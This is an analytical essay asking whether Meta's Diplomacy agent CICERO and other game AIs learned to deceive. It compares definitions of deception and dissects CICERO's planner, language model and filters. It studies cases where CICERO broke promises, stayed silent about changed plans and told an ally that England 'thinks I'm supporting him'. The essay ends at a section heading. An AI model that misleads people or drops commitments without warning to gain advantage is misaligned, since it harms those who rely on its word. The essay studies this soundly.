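# Did superhuman game-playing AIs learn to deceive?

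## The games, and what would count as deception

AI systems have reached or passed expert level at several games where players can gain by misleading each other, including poker, Stratego, the video game StarCraft II and the board game Diplomacy. People have described nearly all of these systems as lying, bluffing or feinting, and some researchers see them as early evidence that software trained to win will learn to deceive. Others answer that a poker bet is not a lie, or that a program that breaks a promise may just have changed its plans.

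The sharpest dispute concerns CICERO, the Diplomacy player that the technology company Meta presented in 2022. Its developers called it "largely honest and helpful", while Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, called it "an expert liar". The two sides disagree partly about facts, especially what the program planned when it sent a given message, and partly about what "deception" means. Mike Lewis, one of CICERO's developers, defended it by saying that its messages matched the moves it planned at the time. A critic can accept this and still object that the program dropped its plans when that was to its advantage and gave its allies no warning. Whether such silence counts as deception depends on the definition, and at least four serious ones are in use.

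### How the games work

In Diplomacy, seven players compete on a map of Europe before the First World War. The map has 34 supply centres, each of which supports one army or fleet for the player who holds it. A player who holds 18 wins outright. There are no dice, and every unit has the same strength, so an attack on a defended province fails unless another unit supports it, often one that belongs to another player. Players therefore negotiate in private before each set of moves, usually two at a time, then write their orders in secret and reveal them simultaneously. The rules don't require anyone to keep a promise, and players call an attack on an ally a stab. Economists would class the negotiations as cheap talk, which means messages that bind no one and don't directly affect the result.

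In Texas hold'em, the form of poker relevant here, each player holds two private cards and shares up to five face-up cards with the other players. In each round of betting, a player can raise the stake, match it, or fold, which means giving up the hand and any money already bet on it. If everyone else folds, the last player wins without showing any cards. A weak hand can therefore win if the others take a bet as a sign of a strong hand and fold.

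Stratego is a two-player war game. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of different ranks, and the opponent sees where they stand but not what they are. When a piece moves onto an enemy piece, the players reveal both, and at least one leaves the board. Whoever captures the enemy Flag wins. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible arrangements above 10³³, compared with 1,326 possible private hands in Texas hold'em. StarCraft II also hides information. Players command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own forces.

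All the systems discussed here learned at least partly through self-play. The program plays against copies of itself, and after each batch of games the training procedure makes the decisions that led to wins more probable. Sokota and colleagues trained their Stratego program from scratch, without any human games, so if it bluffs, it did not copy the bluff from people.

Self-play often aims at an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to play each sign a third of the time at random, since an opponent can exploit any other habit. Games with hidden cards or pieces work the same way on a larger scale, because a player whose moves always match their strength reveals it. In *Lying and Deception in Games* (2019), the economist Joel Sobel finds that equilibrium play that mixes its moves at random is typically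 deceptive when two players have opposed interests and one has private information that the other must infer from a visible action. Deception in this sense does not require anyone to play badly or be naive. Cheap talk is different because it always has an equilibrium in which the listener ignores every message and so cannot be deceived by any of them.

### How strong the systems were

"Superhuman" describes only some of these systems. The 2019 paper on Pluribus, a six-player hold'em program by Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, was titled "Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker". Meta claimed only "human-level play" for CICERO, based on 40 online league games in which it ranked in the top tenth of participants who had played more than once. Park and colleagues make the stronger claim that CICERO "beats human experts".

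*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes DeepNash, DeepMind's Stratego program, as reaching human-expert level. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it ranked third on Gravon, an online games platform. The best humans stayed ahead until Ataraxos, a program by Sokota and colleagues, beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer by 15 wins to 1, with 4 draws. Park and colleagues report that AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, did better than 99.8% of active human players, which still leaves some people above it. So the system whose honesty people argue about most is not superhuman, even by its makers' account.

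### Lies, broken promises, bluffs and silence

Several kinds of behaviour get confused in this debate, and an invented Diplomacy position shows how they differ. France wants England to leave the English Channel unguarded. If France writes "I am not planning to enter the Channel" after deciding to enter it, France lies, because it says something it believes is false so that England will believe it. If France promises to stay out and later goes in, it breaks a commitment, whatever the reason. If France already plans to break the promise when making it, that is premeditated deception, which is what CICERO is accused of. If France just keeps its plans to itself, that is concealment.

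To bluff is to play a weak hand or piece as one might play a stronger one. Poker and Stratego programs of the kind described above exchange no messages with their opponents, so they cannot lie in the ordinary sense, but they may still deceive. The philosopher James Edwin Mahon points out in *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) that people deceive without words when they pack a bag for a journey they will not take, or wear a wedding ring when they are not married.

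A lie is still a lie if nobody believes it, but a speaker deceives someone only if that person comes to believe something false. In Sobel's example, the writer of an inflated letter of recommendation says something false about the candidate, but every reader discounts it, so nobody is misled. A true statement can also deceive if the speaker chooses it for what it falsely suggests. For example, France could truthfully tell England, "Germany asked me to attack you and I was furious", without mentioning that it had agreed.

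### Four definitions

Park and colleagues define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than telling the truth. The word "systematically" excludes accidents, such as a chatbot getting a date wrong. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals. As a practical test, they suggest asking whether people would call the behaviour deceptive in a human being.

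In an appendix, Park and colleagues argue that some current systems may have beliefs and goals after all. They draw on functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system, regardless of what the system is made of. On one version, a system wants something if it is disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if its beliefs were true, and we have reason to attribute wants and beliefs to a system when they explain its behaviour well. Park and colleagues think CICERO's messages meet this standard. They concede that stricter functionalists also require inner representations of the right kind, which behaviour alone does not establish. They also respond to the suggestion that language models only play roles, arguing that a system can learn to play a deceptive one.

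The definition is appealing because it is easy to apply, but it excludes little in a competitive game. Every player trained to win pursues an outcome other than truth, so whether a player counts as deceptive depends entirely on whether false beliefs arise "systematically", and the definition gives no threshold for that.

Francis Rhys Ward and co-authors put intent into the definition instead, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023). Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it for simple games. One agent deceives another about a proposition if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other believes the proposition and is wrong, and the deceiver does not believe it. Each of these terms has a behavioural meaning:

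- An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed it to be false.
- An agent intends an outcome if the outcome is its reason for choosing one policy over another. Roughly, if the outcome were guaranteed anyway, the agent would be content to switch.

Their worked example is close to a bluff. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and a second player sees this and decides whether to attack. Attacking benefits the second player only if the signaller is weak. The signaller gets 2 for not being attacked and 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller defends even when weak, and the second player attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller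 gets 2 by defending but would get only 1 by retreating, because it would be attacked.

The weak signaller meets the conditions for deception. The second player wrongly acts as if the signaller is strong. If peace were guaranteed, the signaller would retreat and collect 3, so it defends to keep the peace and therefore intends the second player's decision. It would defend whether it was strong or weak, so it does not act on the proposition that it is strong and, in the defined sense, does not believe it.

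So although this definition refers to intent, it doesn't imply an inner life any more than Park and colleagues' does. Their definition requires a record of what a system did across many cases, whereas testing Ward's conditions requires knowing what it would have done in different circumstances, which means rerunning it in those circumstances or inspecting how it plans. Sahbane and colleagues did this by checking every possible setting of two toy games, and they warn that the method might become intractable for anything large.

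The philosophers' definitions are older and concern people. On the traditional definition in the Stanford entry, to lie is to make a statement one believes false to another person, intending that person to believe it true. To deceive is to intentionally cause a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan revised both definitions in a 1977 paper. They held that a lie is a breach of faith, so the speaker must think the listener is justified in taking the statement as sincere. Kant's example is a robber who demands to know where his victim keeps his money. On this view, a victim who says "I have no money" does not lie, because the robber has no grounds for expecting the truth. The same is arguably true of Diplomacy, where every player knows that the others may say anything. The philosopher Thomas Carson objected that Chisholm and Feehan's view has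 an absurd consequence, that a notorious liar could never lie to people who distrust him.

Chisholm and Feehan defined deceiving much more broadly. They counted omissions, such as letting someone go on believing something false, and even unintentional cases. Mahon disagrees with part of this, arguing that keeping someone from learning a truth leaves them ignorant, which is different from being mistaken.

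Biologists and game theorists wanted a definition of deception that would also cover creatures without intentions, and Brian Skyrms supplied one in 2010. In his model, a sender observes the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver acts on it. The signal misleads if it lowers the probability the receiver should assign to the true state or raises the probability it should assign to a false one. Skyrms calls this deception if the sender does it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

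Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept the idea behind Skyrms's rule but reject its details. Suppose a ball is under one of three cups, and you lift the third and find nothing. The probability you assign to each remaining cup rises from one in three to one in two, even though one of them is empty. By Skyrms's rule you have been misled, though you have learned something. They say instead that a signal misleads when it leaves the receiver's probabilities, taken as a whole, further from the truth. The receiver doesn't have to end up with a false belief. A big bet at poker, for example, may only raise enough doubt to make an opponent fold.

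They also object that Skyrms measures the sender's profit against what the sender would get if the receiver knew the truth. In one of their games, a sender gets 4 by misleading, 0 if the receiver knows everything, and 12 by sending a signal that carries no information. Misleading is better for the sender than honesty, but it may still be a mistake, because the uninformative signal would earn more. The benefit has to explain why the sender keeps sending the signal. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, objects instead that accounts of this type classify some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive.

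Awkwardly, the corrected account does not count some bluffs as deception. In the war game above, both weak and strong signallers defend, so the second player learns nothing from seeing a defence, and the probability that the signaller is strong stays at 0.9. By Fallis and Lewis's measure, nobody has been misled, and the weak signaller has only withheld its weakness. The same move is deceptive under Ward's conditions. It is also deceptive under Sobel's definition, because he compares a message with the others the sender could have sent, and a retreat would have revealed the truth. Fallis and Lewis saw a version of the problem in fireflies, where females of one species imitate the mating signal of another and eat the males that come. In their first paper, they accepted that this is sneaky but not deceptive once males have adjusted. In *Animal deception and the content of signals*, they later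 offered a new account of what a signal conveys, under which mimicry is deceptive.

### One promise under the four definitions

In the France and England example, France writes, "I will stay out of the Channel", before the autumn moves, and means it. An hour later, Germany offers France help against England. France now plans to enter the Channel and does not write to England again. England relies on the promise and leaves its coast open, and France enters the Channel.

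Park and colleagues would call this a betrayal, because they count a commitment as honest only if it is sincere when made and upheld afterwards. It is less clear whether it meets their definition of deception, because a single broken promise is not systematic. If France breaks its promises in game after game when doing so helps it, and keeps quiet each time, the behavior is systematic, even if France meant every promise when it made it.

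On Ward's conditions, France's promise was not deceptive, because France believed what it said, even though it wanted to influence England's decision. In the hour after Germany's offer, however, England had a false belief that France did not share, and France could have written to correct it. France's silence was deceptive if France stayed silent so that England would leave the coast open. That was the reason if France would have been willing to send a warning had England been certain to leave the coast open anyway. If France, or a program playing France, never considered sending another message, the silence does not meet the condition on intent.

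The philosophers agree that France did not lie, since it believed its statement. They disagree about whether its later silence was deception. Under the traditional definition it was not, because England's false belief came from a sincere message, so France did not knowingly cause it. Chisholm and Feehan would say that France deceived by omission, by letting England keep believing what France now knew to be untrue. Mahon's point about ignorance does not apply here, because England held a false belief and was not just uninformed.

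The signalling account gives a verdict only once someone fixes what the promise is a signal of. If it signals France's plans at the time of writing, it was accurate and misled nobody. If it signals what France will do in the autumn, the answer depends on France's record. Say that France attacks in half of all such seasons, and that it sends the promise before 80% of the seasons in which it stays out and 40% of those in which it attacks. A reader who knows this should put the chance of attack, after a promise, at one in three:

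0.5 × 0.4 / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3

Without the promise, England would have put the chance of an attack at one in two. In a season when the attack comes, the promise has made England's estimate less accurate, and France has gained by it. On this account that is deception, even though France was sincere each time. If France sent the same promise every season, it would not change the estimate of anyone who knew the record, and so would not deceive them.

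If France had already settled with Germany before writing to England, much of the disagreement would disappear. The promise would be a lie on the traditional definition, and Ward's conditions would hold at the moment of writing, provided that France wrote in order to keep the coast open. The signal would be false about both France's plans and its moves, so it would mislead on either reading as long as England gave it some weight. Park and colleagues' definition would still require a pattern, though they call a single case of this kind premeditated deception.

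## How Meta built CICERO to be honest, and what it claimed

Meta's developers built CICERO so that its messages would match its plans when it wrote them but, as several of them said, not so that it would always follow those plans afterwards.

### What the developers claimed

In *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, the 2022 Science article that introduced CICERO, Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues wrote that dishonesty is commonplace in the game, but that they had reached human-level performance by controlling CICERO's dialogue "to be largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". In the 40 league games, CICERO scored 25.8% on average, while its 82 human opponents averaged 12.4%.

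Mike Lewis was more specific on Twitter. He wrote that CICERO is "designed to never intentionally backstab", explaining that "all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take", but that "sometimes it changes its mind". Rock Paper Shotgun's *Meta’s new AI can beat human players at Diplomacy* quotes all three phrases, and *Notes on Meta’s Diplomacy-Playing AI* also quotes the second.

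On 8 December 2022 the team answered questions on Reddit from the account MetaAI_Official, signing with names or initials. Alexander Miller wrote that CICERO doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed, but "does not intentionally lie in an effort to mislead opponents". Noam Brown wrote that "CICERO always inputs the action it actually intends to take" when it composes a message. He added that it might withhold details of its plans from a player it had chosen to attack. Andrew Goff, a three-time Diplomacy world champion who worked on the project, agreed with Miller that CICERO only ever "lied" by accident. He said it meant its messages when it sent them and later changed its plan.

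Goff also said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not To Lie* that CICERO "performs better when it doesn't lie", and that it had learned this just as the best human players do.

Lewis and Brown describe a mechanism, which anyone can compare with the published design. Checking Miller's statement about motive and Goff's about performance requires other evidence. "Largely honest" is the vaguest claim, and the article gives no figure for how often CICERO kept its promises.

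### Teaching a language model to describe a plan

CICERO combines a planner, which chooses moves, with a language model, which writes messages. Meta's team took a fairly small language model already trained on internet text and trained it further on almost 12.9 million messages from 40,408 games on the site webDiplomacy. Some of the players who wrote those messages were lying, so a model that only imitated them would write "I'll stay out of the Channel" wherever players tend to write it, including just before they enter it.

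The team's solution was to attach a plan to every message. This plan, called the intent, was the set of actions that the sender and recipient would most likely take, this turn and in the near future, if neither wrote anything more. The team trained the language model on human messages paired with their intents. During games, the planner supplied the intent and the language model wrote a message to fit it.

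The old games contain no record of what players intended, so the team trained another model to work out from a conversation which moves the players were proposing. They tried to train this labelling model on honest conversations only. Using the moves that players actually made would have paired many false promises of peace with attacks, and the language model would have learned that a promise of peace is a normal thing to write when planning an attack.

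To find the honest conversations, the team built a lie detector without using any labelled examples of lies. Brown, Dinan and colleagues (2022) explain the method in the supplement to the Science article. Given what the players wrote and then did, a language model estimates how likely one of them is to open the next turn with a message such as "you lied to me last turn". The team removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. This method should find the lies that victims notice and complain about, but it would probably miss a player who misled someone with a true statement or by keeping quiet.

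The labelling model then assigned an intent to every message in the collection. It read the conversation up to that message, followed by two invented replies in which both players said they had entered the agreed orders. This pushed it to predict the moves that the message proposed. On 194 messages that the team had labelled by hand, its predictions contained the right orders 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a basic version. The invented replies accounted for six percentage points of the improvement, and removing suspected lies accounted for four.

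The liars' messages stayed in the language model's own training data, but were relabelled with plans that matched what they said. "I'll stay out of the Channel" was paired with a plan to stay out of the Channel, whatever the writer went on to do. CICERO's honesty about its current moves depends mainly on this relabelling.

### From plan to message

Before CICERO writes a message, its planner uses the board and CICERO's conversations with the other players to predict what each of them will do. The planner then chooses a good action in response, which becomes CICERO's half of the intent. Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that using the real planned action "maximizes Cicero's honesty and its ability to coordinate", but risks telling a victim where CICERO will attack.

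For the recipient's half of the intent, the planner instead shortlists moves that the recipient seems reasonably likely to play or would benefit from, and that a human might suggest. It then picks the one that is best for CICERO. CICERO can therefore be honest about its own moves while asking the recipient for a move chosen to benefit CICERO.

Two expert players, both co-authors of the article, judged messages from 126 positions that they had chosen because they found them interesting. They did not know which version of the language model had written each message. They rated 93% of CICERO's messages as consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a version that received no intents and 76% for one that saw only the conversation. These figures are for messages before any filtering.

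According to the article, the planner recomputes the intent every time CICERO sends or receives a message, and CICERO plays the latest intent when the turn ends. League turns allowed five minutes for negotiation, so a promise that was accurate when CICERO made it could be out of date before the turn ended.

For the league, the team also made changes for speed that complicate the idea of a "current plan". A separate machine handled the conversation with each opponent, and another updated the orders. The messaging machines worked independently, so a message from Germany did not interrupt the machine writing to England. CICERO could also reuse an old intent for several outgoing messages if nothing new had come in. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that messages could be slightly out of date relative to other conversations. So the action that CICERO "actually intends to take", in Noam Brown's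 phrase, was the one behind a particular conversation, and the orders could already have changed on the other machine. Any mismatch would usually have been brief, since a message took only 10 to 30 seconds to generate.

### The filters

The language model sometimes wrote messages that contradicted the plan it had received, so the team added a check. A separate model estimates how likely CICERO's planned action for the turn is, given the conversation, first without the new message and then with it. If the message lowers that probability by more than 0.005, CICERO discards it.

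The team calibrated this filter on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of CICERO played against people. Annotators marked 20 of the messages as contradicting the plan. The filter caught 13 of these (65%), but also removed roughly 240 of the other messages (24%). An expert who reviewed its work in five further games thought most of what it removed was poor dialogue or waffle anyway.

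Seven contradictions got through the filter, which lowered the rate from about 2% of all messages to a little under 1% of those that remained. If the 5,277 messages that CICERO sent in the league were similar, around 50 contradicted the plan behind them, or slightly more than one per game. This estimate is rough because it rests on 20 cases from an older version, but it fits Jonathan Gray's modest claim, posted on Reddit from the MetaAI_Official account, that the filter removes "the most egregious cases".

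Another filter scores messages by their usefulness. CICERO generates eight candidates. For each one, the planner predicts how the recipient would act after reading it, then calculates CICERO's expected final score if CICERO takes its planned action. When the expected scores differ enough, CICERO discards the worst three candidates and picks one of the others at random. The team set the threshold so that this would happen about 15% of the time.

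Suppose CICERO is playing France and plans to enter the Channel. Its candidate messages to England are an announcement of this plan, a question about Russia, and a wish of good luck in the north. England would defend after reading the announcement, so that message scores badly and CICERO is likely to drop it. Brown and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where nobody should announce that they are about to play rock.

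When CICERO plans an attack, the check for contradictions removes messages that make the attack look less likely, and the check for value removes messages that give it away. The messages that pass both checks will tend to give the victim little information about the attack. On Fallis and Lewis's account of signalling, a message that doesn't change the reader's estimate of how likely an attack is doesn't mislead them, so this is closer to concealment than to deception.

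However, the value filter selects messages for their effect on another player's decision, which is close to what Ward and his co-authors mean by intent. Their definition of deception also requires a false belief, which can arise when a misleading message gets past the check for contradictions. In calibration, that check missed about a third of contradictions.

### What the plan did not cover

Lewis's statement that all messages correspond to currently planned actions is accurate for the current turn, apart from errors, but not for later turns. If CICERO wrote "I'll support you into Belgium next spring", the planner had not chosen that support. A model trained to imitate people had filled in the later part of the intent by predicting which future moves a human in that conversation would discuss. Brown and colleagues say they did this to save time, and because the board a turn later was so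 uncertain that choosing the best future moves mattered less. The check for contradictions did not cover these promises either, because it tested messages only against CICERO's action for the current turn.

This makes promises about later turns difficult to classify. They were not lies on the traditional definition, since CICERO had no contrary plan. But they were not sincere in the way France's promise was in the earlier example. France had decided to stay out of the Channel, while CICERO had not yet decided what to do on those turns. When the next turn came, the planner started again from the new position. Allies rely on promises like these because an alliance that covers only the current turn is not worth much.

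Intents also cover only moves, though Meta AI says on its project page that CICERO might reassure an ally about its intentions, discuss the wider strategic situation or make casual conversation. The team considered adding other information to the intent, such as third parties' actions or a message's tone, but decided against it because richer intents are harder to label and harder for the planner to choose, and could confuse the language model. As a result, no plan determined whether CICERO told the truth when it wrote that Germany had been complaining about England, or that it had always wanted this alliance.

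Other filters caught some invented statements. The team trained 16 classifiers to tell human messages from corrupted ones, and in a test on 362 messages these detected 83% of the nonsense. The team also blocked about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because the language model used them when it made up facts about a personal life or past games. These filters were aimed at messages that look wrong, so a false statement that fit the position and the conversation could pass.

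The design also allowed CICERO to keep quiet about a changed plan. A separate model, trained on the habits of human players, determined when to write and to whom. Its inputs included the board and the conversation but not CICERO's intent. The team added a rule that CICERO should try to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years. Another rule prompted it to write to a player if its initial plan for the turn involved the two supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. No rule prompted a message when a plan to help someone became a plan to attack them. Some of the messages that critics call premeditated lies involve this kind of silence.

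### How little it cost to break a promise

At the end of a turn, CICERO chose the action with the highest total of two terms:

expected score + 0.003 × ln(probability of the action given the dialogue)

Expected score is the share of the final points that CICERO can expect. A player who wins outright gets 1, and the average over the seven players is 1/7. The probability in the other term comes from a model that imitates people, and estimates how likely a human would be to choose this action after the same conversations. Brown and colleagues say the effect is that CICERO prefers actions consistent with the dialogue when several have similar predicted values.

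How similar they have to be is easy to work out. Suppose CICERO has promised a move, and that a human in its place would make the move with probability 0.5 and stab with probability 0.01. The promised move then has an advantage of:

0.003 × ln(0.5 / 0.01) = 0.003 × 3.91 ≈ 0.012

CICERO breaks its promise if doing so raises its expected score by more than about 0.012, which is 8% of an average player's share. Making the betrayal ten times less likely adds only 0.007 to that threshold.

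The league's scoring system shows how small this threshold is. Games ended after the game year 1908, and each player received points in proportion to the square of their number of supply centres. Suppose CICERO has 7 centres and the others have 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. CICERO's share is 49/188, or 0.261. If it takes one centre from the player with 5, its share rises to 64/194, or 0.330. That is a gain of 0.069, nearly six times the threshold. A stab would be worth it if it raised CICERO's chance of finishing with that centre by about 17 percentage points and changed nothing else.

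CICERO considered only 35 candidate actions per turn, so a very unlikely stab might not make the list. On the first turn, the team multiplied weights of this kind by ten to make the openings more human. If that included the weight in the final choice, the threshold in the example would have been about 0.12 on that turn, a serious obstacle. For the rest of the game, the dialogue term could settle little more than close decisions.

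The dialogue term measures what people tend to do after such a conversation, and people sometimes break promises, so it is also not really a penalty for dishonesty. If the imitation model gave the stab a probability of 0.1, because humans often betray each other in that position, the necessary gain would fall to 0.005.

A promise could even make the stab more attractive. The planner predicted the other players' moves partly from their conversations with CICERO. If it predicted that England would believe France's promise and leave the coast undefended, it would also calculate that an attack there was likely to succeed. The planner allowed for players who ignore the conversation and look after their own interests, so it would not always predict such trust. But its predictions of the other players mostly used weights larger than 0.003, up to 0.3, so it generally predicted that they would stick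 more closely to the conversation than CICERO itself had to.

A human player would weigh the gain from breaking a promise against the loss of trust. CICERO could account for that loss only indirectly. The part of the program that estimated expected scores took the board and recent moves as input, so it may have learned that attacked neighbours tend to fight back. But it received no messages, so it could not distinguish an attack that broke a promise from the same attack with no promise before it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that CICERO did not model how its dialogue would affect its relationships over the rest of the game.

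Adam Lerer, another of the developers, cited this weakness in a comment quoted in *Notes on Meta's Diplomacy-Playing AI*. He said the team had abandoned deception partly because CICERO "wasn't very good at reasoning about the long-term cost of lying". This is a sensible reason to stop a program from lying, but it applies equally to breaking promises, and the team let the planner decide whether to do that.

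The same essay quotes an objection from the writer Gwern, who argued that honesty is a property of a whole system and that honest parts can add up to deceptive behaviour. He suggested that training might teach CICERO that certain statements lead to betrayals that benefit it later, even if it never plans one. This doesn't quite work as stated, because CICERO's self-play involved no messages and so could not teach it what any statement leads to. A weaker version of the objection still holds, because self-play could teach CICERO that it benefits when a neighbour's units are far away, and CICERO asks other players for the moves that are best for itself. It might sincerely suggest that England send its fleets north, then find a turn later that the Channel is empty and an attack is now worthwhile. Each message would have matched CICERO's plan at the time, but following the suggestion would still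 have left England open to an attack that nobody had planned. The published tests do not measure how often this happened. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) later examined CICERO's deception in two dozen games against people.

### Did CICERO do better when it did not lie?

No published experiment tests Goff's claim directly. Such a test would need two versions of CICERO playing against similar opponents, one that lies when the planner predicts that lying will help and one that doesn't. Meta may have had something like the first version at some point. Lerer spoke of abandoning deception, and Screenshot Media's *Meta’s new AI can deceive and beat humans* reports that early versions were "outright deceptive" until the researchers added filters. But Meta's paper and its supplement contain no results for such a version.

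The closest test of whether CICERO needed to link its messages to its plans is a set of simulated games in which one program played against six copies of another. One variant of CICERO wrote its messages without intents or filters, so they were not tied to its plans. It imitated what strong human players write, presumably including their lies. Against six copies of a program that imitated human play, this variant scored 35.5%, slightly more than the standard version's 32.0%. Against six copies of CICERO, it scored 14.5%, where an equal share would be 14.3%. Removing the link between messages and plans therefore did not lower CICERO's score in these games.

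This is weak evidence against Goff, because the simulated opponents were bad judges of honesty. Brown and colleagues found that the imitators responded to the number of messages they received, and the content had no visible effect. When CICERO sent about four times as many messages, its score against them rose from 32.0% to 50.4%. The copies of CICERO, by contrast, hardly responded to extra messages. Goff's argument is about people, who remember a lie and stop cooperating. Emily Dinan said on Reddit, again under the MetaAI_Official account, that the team did not try a version without intents on human players, because it would probably have frustrated them and they would soon have recognised it as an AI.

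One small piece of evidence supports Goff's view. The expert who reviewed the filter for contradictions found no case where it had blocked an inconsistent message that would have helped CICERO. But this was one person's review of five games, and the inconsistent messages were mistakes by the language model, so a lie that the planner had chosen for its value might have worked better.

Goff's suggestion that CICERO learned to be honest is harder to defend. CICERO learned the value of positions by playing against itself, but those games had no dialogue, so it had no chance to learn whether lying helps. The developers chose honesty when they decided what to feed the language model. For the same reason, USC ICT's *AI learns the art of Diplomacy* (2022), a republished news report, is wrong to say that the agent learned "on its own" to balance deception and honesty.

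Goff also told Vice that it "didn't matter" if CICERO gave away an attack, and that it performed better even when it openly told its victims. The team still kept the value filter, which was meant to stop such leaks. To test the filter, they asked Diplomacy experts to compare messages. When the experts had a preference, 62% of the time it was for the message the filter had kept.

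## The CICERO messages that critics call premeditated lies

Peter Park, a postdoctoral fellow at MIT, found Meta's claim that CICERO's dialogue was largely honest "suspiciously rosy and overconfident", he told Courthouse News in May 2024. Betraying allies at the right moment is a big advantage in Diplomacy, and he doubted that a program could finish in the top 10% without doing it. Meta had released data from CICERO's games along with its article, so Park and four co-authors went through the transcripts.

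Park and colleagues posted their results as a preprint in August 2023, and the journal Patterns published the paper in May 2024. By then Park was calling CICERO "a master of deception". Their case rests on four examples. Two come from game 438141, in which CICERO played France against human opponents and finished with more than twice as many territories as the runner-up. They cite Haydn Belfield for an attack by Austria on Russia, and Emily Dinan, one of CICERO's own developers, for a remark about a phone call.

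### A promise about the North Sea

The North Sea borders England's east coast, so a hostile fleet there seriously threatens England. Playing France, CICERO asked Germany which of them should move in, and the two agreed on an invasion. CICERO then promised to defend England, which did not know about the plan, if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany to go ahead and added, "England thinks I'm supporting him."

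Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception because they think CICERO never intended to keep the commitment. They argue that CICERO can't have just changed its mind, since it had planned with Germany to betray England before it allied with England. In 2022, the developers replied to charges of this kind by saying that CICERO meant its messages when it sent them and sometimes changed its plans afterwards.

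The order of the messages is a problem for that reply. The hostile plan seems to come before the promise, so CICERO would have had to change its mind twice, from attacking England to supporting it and then back again. It could not have planned both at once with the same unit. Supporting England "if anyone invades" means ordering a unit to support England's unit before anyone knows whether an attack is coming, and the supporting unit can't also support the German attack.

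However, the critics use CICERO's earlier messages to Germany to infer what it was planning when it wrote to England. Asking who should move into the North Sea is not the same as deciding to attack. If CICERO settled on the attack only after writing to England, a single change of plan would be enough to explain its behavior. Park and colleagues' argument depends on reading the first exchange with Germany as a decision.

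### How CICERO could have come to write it

CICERO recalculated its plan whenever it sent or received a message, so it could have reversed its plan twice in one turn, but each reversal would still need a cause. When CICERO chose its own orders, it gave the conversation so little weight that a friendly message from England could change only a close decision. Messages could have a bigger effect by changing its predictions of other players' moves, but Germany's agreement should have made the attack look more promising. Park and colleagues describe nothing that would explain a switch to England's side after Germany agreed.

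Alternatively, the separate machine that wrote to England could still have been using a plan from before the agreement with Germany. Its promise would then have matched "the plan" in Lewis's sense, even though another part of CICERO was already arranging the attack. This explanation requires just one change of plan, but it works only if the messages were close together, since CICERO usually took less than a minute to write one.

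A mistake by the language model is at least as likely. Brown and colleagues observed that, before filtering, the model frequently contradicted what CICERO had said in conversations with other players. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledged that the model was weak at handling hostile plans. People rarely announce an attack to the victim, so the training data contained few examples of what to write when the plan was to attack the recipient. Given such a plan, the model may have defaulted to the reassuring message that a human would usually write in that conversation. The filter for contradictions should have stopped the message, but it let through roughly one contradiction per league game, so one in this game would not be surprising.

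CICERO's design had no step at which it decided to promise support so that England would leave the sea open. The closest thing to such a step was the value filter. Suppose the plan was to attack and one of the eight candidate messages was a false promise of support. The filter would have scored that message well, since a reassured England is easier to attack. But the filter discarded only the three lowest-scoring messages, so it would have raised the promise's chance of selection from one in eight to one in five. It also acted on only a minority of occasions.

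Park and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write that CICERO planned "in advance to build a fake alliance". The messages fit that claim, but CICERO's published design makes a mistake or an outdated plan a more likely explanation.

The verdict under each definition depends on what CICERO planned when it made the promise. If it planned to support England, it was sincere and later broke a commitment. If it planned to attack, the promise was false about its own plan. The traditional definition of lying and Ward's conditions for deception would also require that CICERO made the promise in order to influence England. A slip wouldn't meet that requirement, although one that the value filter favoured would come close. The plan matters less under the signalling account. If England trusted the promise, its estimate of the danger became less accurate and France benefited, but this counts as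 deception only if CICERO did it regularly.

### "England thinks I'm supporting him"

CICERO's remark to Germany looks more damning than the promise, because a person who wrote it would know that England was mistaken. But the way CICERO produced messages allows for a less dramatic explanation. According to Brown and colleagues, the language model's input included CICERO's conversations with all six other players. The model therefore had access to the promise to England when it wrote to Germany. It also had a plan for what France and Germany would do, but the plan contained nothing about what England believed, so the model added that part itself.

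If CICERO's plan had changed, the remark would mean that England was still relying on something CICERO had written under an earlier plan. That reading is coherent, but it rules out the excuse that the promise had dropped out of the program's records. CICERO now had a plan to attack, and it had correctly described England's false belief to the player who would benefit from it. Nothing in the critics' account suggests that CICERO corrected England.

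Chisholm and Feehan would call that deception by omission. Under Ward's conditions, it matters why England received no correction. The component that timed the messages had no access to CICERO's plans, so the silence may not have served any purpose. But if the language model had drafted a warning, the value filter would probably have given it a low score.

The remark may also be just imitation. People who plot together in Diplomacy often tell each other what the victim believes, and a model trained on their messages would learn to do the same. In that case, the remark is weak evidence of what CICERO was planning when it made the promise. The behaviour is still deceptive by Park and colleagues' practical test, which depends on what we would call the same behaviour in a human.

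### The demilitarised zone

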